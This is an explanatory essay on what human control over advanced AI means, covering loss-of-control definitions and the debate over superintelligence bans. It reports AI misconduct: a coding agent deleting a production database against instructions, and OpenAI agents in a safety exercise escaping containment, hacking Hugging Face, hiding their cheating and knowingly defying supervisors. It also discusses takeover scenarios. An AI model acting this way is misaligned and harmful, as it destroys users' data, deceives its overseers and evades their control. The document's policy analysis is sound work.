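# Human control over advanced AI as a policy goal: what it means and whether it can last

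## What human control over AI means, and what would make it last

Human control over artificial intelligence is the ability of people, individually or together, to set goals and reliably achieve them, including goals about what AI systems may do. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups all name it as an aim. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate on that warning lists earlier British commitments on the subject, including the declaration governments signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. People who want to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) and people who want to build it both appeal to human control, so they can't all mean the same thing by it.

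Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. The word "meaningful" mattered because armed forces could already point to an operator somewhere in the "kill chain", which critics thought was far too loose a standard. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that the operator often has partial information, little time and a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes. In 2017 the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute promotes, included a version for AI in general, under which people should choose whether and how to hand decisions to machines. When Conn (2017) put this to experts for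 *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, the psychologist Joshua Greene found it unclear what would even break the principle, since in some sense a human has delegated every decision an AI system makes. In 2025 Liu and Xu still found no definition that everyone accepts.

### Setting goals and getting them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that academics, AI companies and governments warn about losing control of AI but seldom say what control is. They observe that most of this literature is about failing to constrain an AI system, and that it only briefly explains how that failure would lead to losing the things people care about, such as a steady supply of food. They start instead from those things, which control over a system may not be enough to secure. For example, a farmer with perfect control of his fields may still go hungry if he can't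 cook.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which nobody can reliably win by buying a ticket. The "entity" is whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company or a state, and the "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach them. They write the relation as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. An entity controls a particular goal if the function returns yes for at least one system available to it, so it can control one goal and not another. Control is never absolute, because a high chance of success is not a guarantee.

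They name four things an entity needs. To see how these work, suppose the operator of a national electricity grid hands dispatch to an AI system. Dispatch is the continuous choice of which power stations run, and how hard, so that supply matches demand.

The operator has to be able to set goals and change them later. Its usual goal might be to keep the lights on at the lowest cost, but during a gas shortage the government might want hospitals and home heating to come before price. If the operator's engineers can put that priority into the software the same afternoon, the operator still sets the goals. But it has lost some control if the objective is built into a supplier's model and changing it takes months of retraining, even if there are no power cuts.

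Human control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Meters report the state of the grid, the software picks an output for each station, the stations respond, and the meters report again. In a second loop above this one, the staff watch the software and correct it, and this loop can fail even while the grid runs well. The dashboard may show averages that hide near misses. The staff may be able to reach the power stations only through the software they distrust. Chin and colleagues use a theorem from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, which holds that a good regulator needs a good model of what it regulates. Dispatchers who haven't balanced a grid by hand for five years no longer have a good model of the grid.

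A system also needs enough capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety", to counter whatever disturbances its surroundings produce, such as two stations failing in the same blizzard or a million car chargers switching on together. Speed matters as well as size, since a crew that can fix any fault in ten minutes cannot stop one that spreads in ten seconds. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If the software never turns on a reserve plant because running it costs money, the plant doesn't help in a blizzard.

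Last, the goals of the parts must serve the goal of the whole. Dispatch software that is scored on fuel costs will cut the reserve margin, which saves money but leaves the country short when it needs the reserve. Tighter rules can help, but they usually make a system less capable. A dispatch system that is barred from doing anything unusual, for example, can't take the unusual steps that a blizzard may require.

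None of this requires an engineer to approve every instruction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about supervision generally: limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can preserve control if they leave people able to constrain the system when conditions change. The paper also raises the possibility that an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run an essential service afterwards. A grid operator that has let its human dispatchers go, for example, would have no one to take over if it shut the system down.

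The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues include the case of an airline chatbot that promised a discount against company policy, and they acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. This breadth helps in working out why an organisation failed, but it would make the definition unworkable as a legal trigger because every mishandled promotion would qualify. They also let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals, so two honest people could disagree about whether anyone controls the same grid.

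A deeper worry is that an entity could stay "in control" by wanting less. A population that had learned to want only what its machines supplied would almost count as being in control. Chin and colleagues could reply that losing the ability to set goals in some domain is itself a loss of control. That seems right, but it depends heavily on telling a free change of mind from a forced one, which is hard to do from outside.

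### Definitions that start from the machine

Official texts mostly focus on the AI system and whether people can still constrain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of them in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which some 30 governments commissioned, uses a stricter definition, under which systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader one, which includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

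These differences affect how real cases are classified. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but not under the 2025 report's wording, because people easily regained control. Anyone counting incidents of lost control will therefore find many or none, depending on which definition they use. The definition seems to have changed somewhat in the report's 2026 edition. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a summary for security professionals, describes regaining control as expensive or even impossible, which would include cases where control can still be regained.

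The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 report, also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine the people in charge, either because somebody built them to resist interference or because their goals diverge from what their developers intended. In passive loss, people stop overseeing the systems. This can happen even if the software doesn't misbehave, because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, staff trust it too much, or competitors are automating and nobody wants to be slower. The grid operator could suffer either kind of loss.

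The great advantage of defining control by how the machine behaves is that people can test it, for example by checking whether a model stops when told to. But such definitions miss cases where the software obeys every command and the operator's staff no longer know which command to give. They also miss cases where AI overwhelms an institution without taking charge of anything. Chin and colleagues mention courts, where fake evidence is now easy to generate but hard to check. A court that receives more of it than it can handle has lost control of its own work.

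### Oversight, and someone to answer for the outcome

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, though laws often ask for "human oversight" as if the two were the same. Control uses technical or operational means, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. On a power grid, a hard limit that the software cannot exceed is control, while an inquiry into a blackout is oversight.

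Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs control behind it. An alarm that alerts an engineer to an odd pattern is oversight, but it prevents a blackout only if the engineer can then intervene. Oversight without control can still be worth having where people can undo the damage. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer the next morning can often reverse it, but nobody can undo a night without heating during a blackout.

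All oversight also depends on being able to notice a failure, which Manheim and Homewood say is sometimes impossible. Some systems run too fast for anyone to watch, and others make changes whose effects even their developers don't understand. Manheim and Homewood conclude that having a human in the loop shows nothing by itself, because some designers include a person only as a formality and never intend to respect that person's judgement. The developer has to argue, for each risk, that the supervision works. They concede that the distinction between control and oversight can be a matter of description. A production line with a human inspector can be called an automated line under oversight or a single system with control built in. Either description is acceptable as long as whoever runs the line says which risk the inspector is there to stop.

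In policy use, meaningful human control means that people have the information, time, authority and responsibility to shape an outcome, rather than just formally approving it. The most developed philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which adapts a theory of moral responsibility to derive two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

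Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would still respond correctly if either changed. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but was later found to be tracking the snow in the background of the wolf pictures instead of the animals. Likewise, a dispatch system might protect hospitals for years only because they happen to be on cheap parts of the network.

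Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who both understands what the system can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

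Meaningful human control differs from setting and achieving goals, and people can have either without the other. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* notes that engineers usually think of control as a causal link between controller and machine. Tracking replaces this link with a fit between the machine's behaviour and people's reasons. A grid with responsive software and a properly informed chief engineer could satisfy both conditions for meaningful control, so that someone is answerable for it, and still fail in a blizzard because it has too few power stations. Conversely, a company could achieve all its goals through a system that no individual in it understands. Meaningful control also doesn't make an outcome good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and that is why the commander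 is guilty.

Designers have since applied the framework to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the framework has a weakness because the relevant reasons, weighed against each other, may not favour one best action. If the operator must cut power to one of two towns and the considerations don't settle which, it is unclear what the software should track and what the engineer would be answering for. The framework is still usable, but somebody has to make some choices before the software can follow them. In the case of the two towns, a software supplier should probably not make that choice.

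### How bad, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues propose to measure loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control causes maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

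Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage. The figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the damage exceeded 1 billion dollars, and they adjusted that amount for inflation. They plot the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where the score is 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(550 trillion), which puts the threshold at 62. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios causes around 30 billion dollars of damage, so all of them are well above the threshold, and four end in extinction.

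The vocabulary is useful, but the numbers are less informative than the graph suggests, because Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence and used the same dollar figure for both axes. The second axis was meant to distinguish a short, terrible event from a modest one that nobody can stop, but the two would appear at the same point on the graph if they cost the same. The scale also leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, without any single event whose cost could be estimated.

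### One system, the firms, the future

"Keep humans in control" can refer to controlling a particular AI system, controlling the firms that build such systems, or preserving humanity's say over its own future. These meanings should be kept apart because, as Chin and colleagues argue, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In their running example, a delivery company lets its driver decide how to take a corner but still controls what it cares about, whether the parcels arrive. If the driver steals the load, the company loses that control to him.

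A firm can have complete control over its model while the public may have no say in what the firm asks it to do. Governments can leave this gap in place for years. In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by January 2026 the government had published no such bill, according to the House of Lords Library. Better engineering doesn't give the public a say. If anything, it raises the stakes, because a perfectly steerable model adds to the power of whoever steers it.

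A state might also have full legal power to inspect, fine and close a company whose engineers cannot reliably direct their own model. That power lets the state stop the company from using the model, provided the state finds out about the problem in time, but it doesn't fix the model.

Humanity as a whole can lose control of AI even if control holds at both of those levels. Humanity has no central authority and no control loop that anyone designed, and its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. Chin and colleagues think it would lose control through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them sensible. Every grid operator, bank and ministry could have an AI system that follows instructions and a competent regulator, and people could still lose control of the overall outcome.

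The reverse is more common and less frightening. When Air Canada's chatbot offered a passenger a discount that the airline's policy ruled out, the airline lost control of one small goal without any loss of control for humanity as a whole. But small failures can spread. Chin and colleagues cite a figure that three companies had 88 per cent of business use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault in one firm's service could affect a great many organisations on the same day.

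Proposals tend to act on one level but appeal to people because of concerns about another. Permission limits and shutdown tests act on systems. For firms, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses regulatory control alongside what it calls collective control, meaning formal methods of group decision, such as voting, that would let people with a stake in a model shape choices during its development. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by over 100 British parliamentarians, is concerned with humanity's future. It wants a ban on developing superintelligence because it fears an existential threat, which a user's right to override a chatbot would do nothing to address. The ban also wouldn't give the grid operator back its dispatchers.

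### When a rule lasts

A rule can last in three senses, and it may last in one but not another. It stays in law if nobody repeals it and no court or higher authority overrides it. It stays enforced if somebody checks for breaches and acts on them. It stays effective if it still achieves its purpose as the technology changes.

A law requiring human approval can still be enforced after it has stopped giving people control. Suppose parliament requires a qualified engineer to approve every instruction from the dispatch software. Ten years later, the law is unchanged, and inspectors check the signatures every spring and fine the operator for any that are missing. But the software now issues an instruction every two seconds instead of a dozen an hour, and the engineer approves them by holding down a key.

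Something similar happened at Starbucks Korea in May 2026. The company ran a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written and that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that seven people took part in a four-stage approval, that some signed without opening the attachments, and that someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Although this was a company procedure and not a law, it followed the same pattern, in which people go through the required steps without preventing what the steps were meant to prevent.

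A rule can also stop working without anyone being negligent. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes an adult on board who can take over. If the same car is used to carry children without an adult, the plan fails even though its text is unchanged. Other rules may work well enough but lack a basis in statute. British guidance for regulators says it is vital to be able to intervene in an AI system's operation and interrupt it if necessary. Because the guidance rests on non-statutory principles, ministers could drop it without asking parliament.

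The tests can conflict. Control requires the ability to reset goals, so a statute that nobody can amend might stay in force for decades but stop providing control within the first few years. Chin and colleagues give an example from emergency medicine. In the early 2000s, civilian ambulance crews could follow the standard protocol for catastrophic limb bleeding exactly, using the equipment they had been issued, and still not give the best treatment, because the protocol had fallen behind what medics had learned in Afghanistan and Iraq. Bringing the tourniquet back into the protocol helped patients in a way that stricter enforcement would not have.

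## The case for banning AI that nobody could control

People who want to ban superintelligence think nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Doctors could fix an outdated ambulance protocol because they were still in charge of it, but supporters of a ban believe that building superintelligence would leave nobody able to fix anything, including the mistake of building it. They therefore see the decision not to build it as the only reliable form of control.

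ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which could arrive before 2030. The group says that no method exists to contain or control such a system, and that it could cause human extinction wherever somebody built it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". If a superintelligence could overpower governments, a ban is useful only before one exists, and nobody knows how much notice there will be.

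### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five empirical premises and one moral one.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed soon. (Empirical.)
2. Nobody has a method for controlling such a system, and nobody is likely to find one in time. (Empirical: a claim about the present and a forecast.)
3. A superintelligence that people couldn't control might well take away their power over their own future, or kill them. (Empirical, though nobody can test it safely.)
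4. People could not reverse this. (Empirical.)
5. Nobody should run a serious risk of permanent catastrophe for the sake of benefits that can wait. (Moral.)
6. By prohibiting superintelligence, governments can prevent it or at least delay it a great deal. (Empirical, and mostly about politics.)

If all six premises are true, governments should prohibit superintelligence. The moral premise is about serious risks, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at only one in ten can still accept the argument.

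It has become harder to deny that companies may succeed soon. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate appears in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes a ban.

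Supporters of a ban can point to a recent safety exercise in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. This is good evidence that a leading developer couldn't reliably contain its existing systems, but weaker evidence that nobody will learn to contain more capable ones, since engineers often learn from such failures. Supporters would answer that engineers can learn from failures only if people survive them.

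The forecast that no method of control will be found in time needs its own argument. *Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligent systems would absorb power instead of granting it. If a system resisted control, the more capable side would probably win. But Aguirre thinks people would lose control even of a willing system, because it would work too fast and in too much depth for them to follow. Suppose a president asks a loyal superintelligence to run a war. It makes ten thousand decisions in a morning and explains each one honestly, but the president has time to read only three explanations. The president could overrule some of the other decisions, but doing so without understanding them would usually be foolish. Because an enemy with a similar system would exploit any delay, the president could not stop to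 study them either, and would soon be commander-in-chief in name only.

Speed alone doesn't seem to justify so strong a conclusion. Presidents already depend on generals and scientists who know far more than they do, and they usually keep control of them. It helps that the experts think at human speed, and that a president can ask a second expert to check the first. Developers hope to recreate those conditions by having AI systems check each other. Much of the disagreement between people who want a ban and people who would rather regulate is about whether that can work, and nobody has tried it on a superintelligence.

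Losing control of a system would more or less have to be permanent if the system could defeat every attempt to correct it. But if people lose control slowly enough, they could notice and reverse the loss, so the premise of permanence is stronger for a sudden takeover than for gradual disempowerment.

### A ban until when?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

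The declaration of the "Stop the Race to Replace Humans" campaign sets nearly the same conditions and lists the prohibition as one of seven clauses on keeping humans in charge. Other clauses call for off-switches, for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control, and for a rule against designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. So the campaign also wants a good deal of control over AI that falls short of superintelligence.

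The declaration requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, while the Statement requires consensus that it will be done safely. If a laboratory proved that a safe method exists and a competitor then skipped it to save three months, that would meet the declaration's scientific condition but not the Statement's.

Neither text specifies who would judge whether the conditions hold. An international panel like the one behind the International AI Safety Report could assess whether scientists agree, but somebody would have to choose its members, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that want to build stronger ones. Public buy-in is no easier to establish. A poll costs little but measures opinion only superficially, and a referendum in one country wouldn't speak for people elsewhere, who would face the same risk. As long as nobody may build a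 superintelligence, any consensus about its safety also has to rest on theory and on evidence from weaker systems. Critics could fairly say that such a ban might never end, and supporters could reply that it shouldn't end unless the evidence becomes good enough.

A permanent ban doesn't need anyone to judge whether the conditions for lifting it have been met, but the legislature can still repeal it. A company that wants the ban lifted would have to win a vote in the legislature, whereas with a conditional ban it would have to convince whoever certifies that the conditions hold. That might be easier or harder, depending on who the certifier is.

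### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled its text on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes its aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

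The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system needs to fit only one. The first part, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 3 September), instead covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The change matters because a good 2026 model arguably already meets the early wording. The second part covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

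The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in under 12 days. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who write weak rules.

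Stan reports that companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI after the pause. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, as well as the destruction of any superintelligence.

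The broadest clause concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six traits include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Reason notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside or outside a company.

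Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using export controls for the same purpose.

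Several AI company employees have endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". By November Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

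### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. ControlAI's draft text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective Britain's armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

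Developing such a system, deliberately or recklessly, would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. For a company, the maximum fine would be £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the model and the equipment behind it. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The ban would bind the government as well as private companies.

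The draft also regulates what might lead to superintelligence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, as far as the suppliers know, what for. The draft lists four skills that an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills, for example by filtering training data. Anyone who set out to produce such an improvement would be committing the offence of facilitating superintelligence, which carries the same maximum sentence of life. Automating AI research would be a separate offence with the same penalties.

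Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI, and could bar the company from watching the test or keeping the detailed results. The Home Secretary could suspend work that risked contributing to superintelligence. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could also order a company to stop for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule, and could then renew the order. The draft requires ministers to create protections for whistleblowers and for companies that report their own accidents. It also requires them to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

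On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The signatories asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing".

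The government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach. In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan accepted that the possibility of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence being developed "must be taken seriously". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published the day Sobel presented the bill, reported that the government was also "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

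The bill's second reading, the first proper debate on its principles, was set for Friday 13 November 2026, but that date did not guarantee a debate. Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills usually wait behind others for the little time the Commons gives to backbenchers' legislation, and if time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by objecting. Even after a successful debate, the bill would have needed more parliamentary time, which the government had no reason to provide because it opposed the bill.

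### Could a regulator use these definitions in advance?

A ban on development has to apply before the banned system exists, and neither definition of superintelligence works well that early. The American definition, which compares AI with human performance, is at least testable, given an agreed list of domains and standard of human skill. But a regulator can test only a model that has already been trained. By then the developer has broken the ban and, if the argument for the ban is right, may be unable to undo the consequences.

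It is even harder to test whether a system could disempower humanity or defeat the British state, because only the disaster itself would be conclusive. A regulator would have to infer the answer from smaller trials, such as whether the system can break into a copy of a police network. The British definition also depends on how strong the authorities are, so a system might stop counting as superintelligence only because the police improved their computer security. And because the draft lists its verbs as alternatives, a narrow hacking program that could get round the intelligence services and do serious damage might qualify, even if it couldn't do simple tasks outside hacking, such as writing a letter.

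ControlAI had earlier worked with Sobel on a different definition for an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under this definition, a system must be able to do all three, so one that could escape its operators and damage a single country might not qualify.

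The sponsors' answer is to regulate the warning signs, which creates another problem. Reason points out that the American bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that in September the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursors, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw AI that the leading companies already use. Casar has said, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that doesn't answer the objection. A supporter could accept that the bill covers today's most advanced models, since the aim is to stop before superintelligence. That position is coherent, but it means a much broader ban than the bill's title suggests.

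ControlAI's draft handles this better in one respect, because it mostly targets improvements in dangerous skills, while the American bill targets having them at all. Under the draft, a company could keep running an existing model that is good at hacking but couldn't set out to make it better at hacking. An expert can compare two versions of a model on the same test without deciding how close either is to superintelligence.

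The draft's rule on automated research is weaker than it looks. An AI system counts as acting with "material autonomy" only if no person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage. The draft doesn't require that person to understand what they are approving. It disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four dangerous skills, but has no similar provision for research. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law by paying someone to approve each stage, just as the engineer at the power grid approved instructions by holding down a key.

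Vagueness is a serious objection to the definitions of superintelligence, but a weaker objection to prohibition itself. Nuclear law restricts materials that inspectors can measure, and it applies before anyone assembles a bomb. The nearest equivalents in these bills are the computing threshold and the register of computing customers. Deception and manipulation are much harder to measure, and a criminal offence that depends on them would give prosecutors a great deal of discretion.

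### Rivals, and the benefits forgone

One argument against a ban is that a country that bans superintelligence hands it to a competitor. Donald Trump made this argument at the United Nations in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promising to keep America ahead of China, Roll Call reported.

Aguirre's argument responds directly to the concern about rivals. If a superintelligence would absorb its owner's power, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and a country that stays out of the race gives up nothing of value. But this depends entirely on the claim that nobody could control the system, so the disagreement about rivals is largely a disagreement about control. A president who sees even a fair chance of controlling a superintelligence may decide to join the race, particularly if the alternative is that a rival controls it.

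Even if Aguirre's argument is right, a ban in one country gives limited protection. ControlAI says that superintelligence could cause extinction if anyone builds it anywhere, and its British draft doesn't cover work done wholly abroad. Supporters therefore present national bans as a step towards a treaty. In evidence to the House of Commons of Canada, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, asked for both an international agreement that restricts precursors such as recursive self-improvement and a Canadian ban on building superintelligence. A treaty would also have to let states check on each other.

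Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promotes an earlier bill and cites two of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. These statements support a treaty more than they support acting first. Casar doesn't think the domestic rules should wait for a treaty, and says that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

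The objection that bears most directly on the moral premise is that a superintelligence people could control might cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions during a delay. Supporters reply that most of what people want from AI doesn't require superintelligence. Casar has mentioned "medical breakthroughs", and according to the declaration, AI tools that people can control will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Their reply is plausible for many uses, but the American pause would also stop work on new frontier models well short of superintelligence, which might produce some of the breakthroughs.

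Suppose building superintelligence now carries a chance p of permanent catastrophe, and waiting would lower that chance to q. Let V be the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, and D the value of the benefits lost by waiting. Waiting is worth it if (p − q) × V is greater than D. For example, a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would be worth it if the benefits lost were less than a twentieth of V. Since V includes all future generations, supporters of a ban think this condition is easy to meet.

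It is easy only if waiting lowers the risk. If nobody learned anything about control in ten years, q would equal p, and people would have given up the benefits only to postpone the same risk. A conditional ban therefore needs a serious programme of control research alongside it. ControlAI's draft doesn't include one and might even hinder such research, because it doesn't accept as a defence that work towards superintelligence was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

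## The case for building advanced AI under binding rules

Some people who fear losing control of AI think a ban would make it harder to learn how to keep control. They want companies to keep building advanced AI while outsiders have the legal power to test, delay and stop models. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is a leading AI developer, has set out the most prominent version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

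### Why keep building?

Amodei thinks many actors can build powerful AI, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first. A ban that held in America and Britain but not in China would stop the companies that Western governments can inspect, but not the others. Supporters of a ban answer that nobody gains by winning a race to build a machine that takes its owner's power. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

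Amodei also thinks researchers learn about control mainly from capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment (whether their goals match what people intend) was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can cheat, manipulate and hack, which gives researchers real failures to examine. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of research on such models, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

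Lessons from a model that people can contain may not apply to one that they can't. A conditional ban would make this problem worse because researchers would have even weaker systems to study. But a ban that works would also stop anyone from building a model for which those lessons fail.

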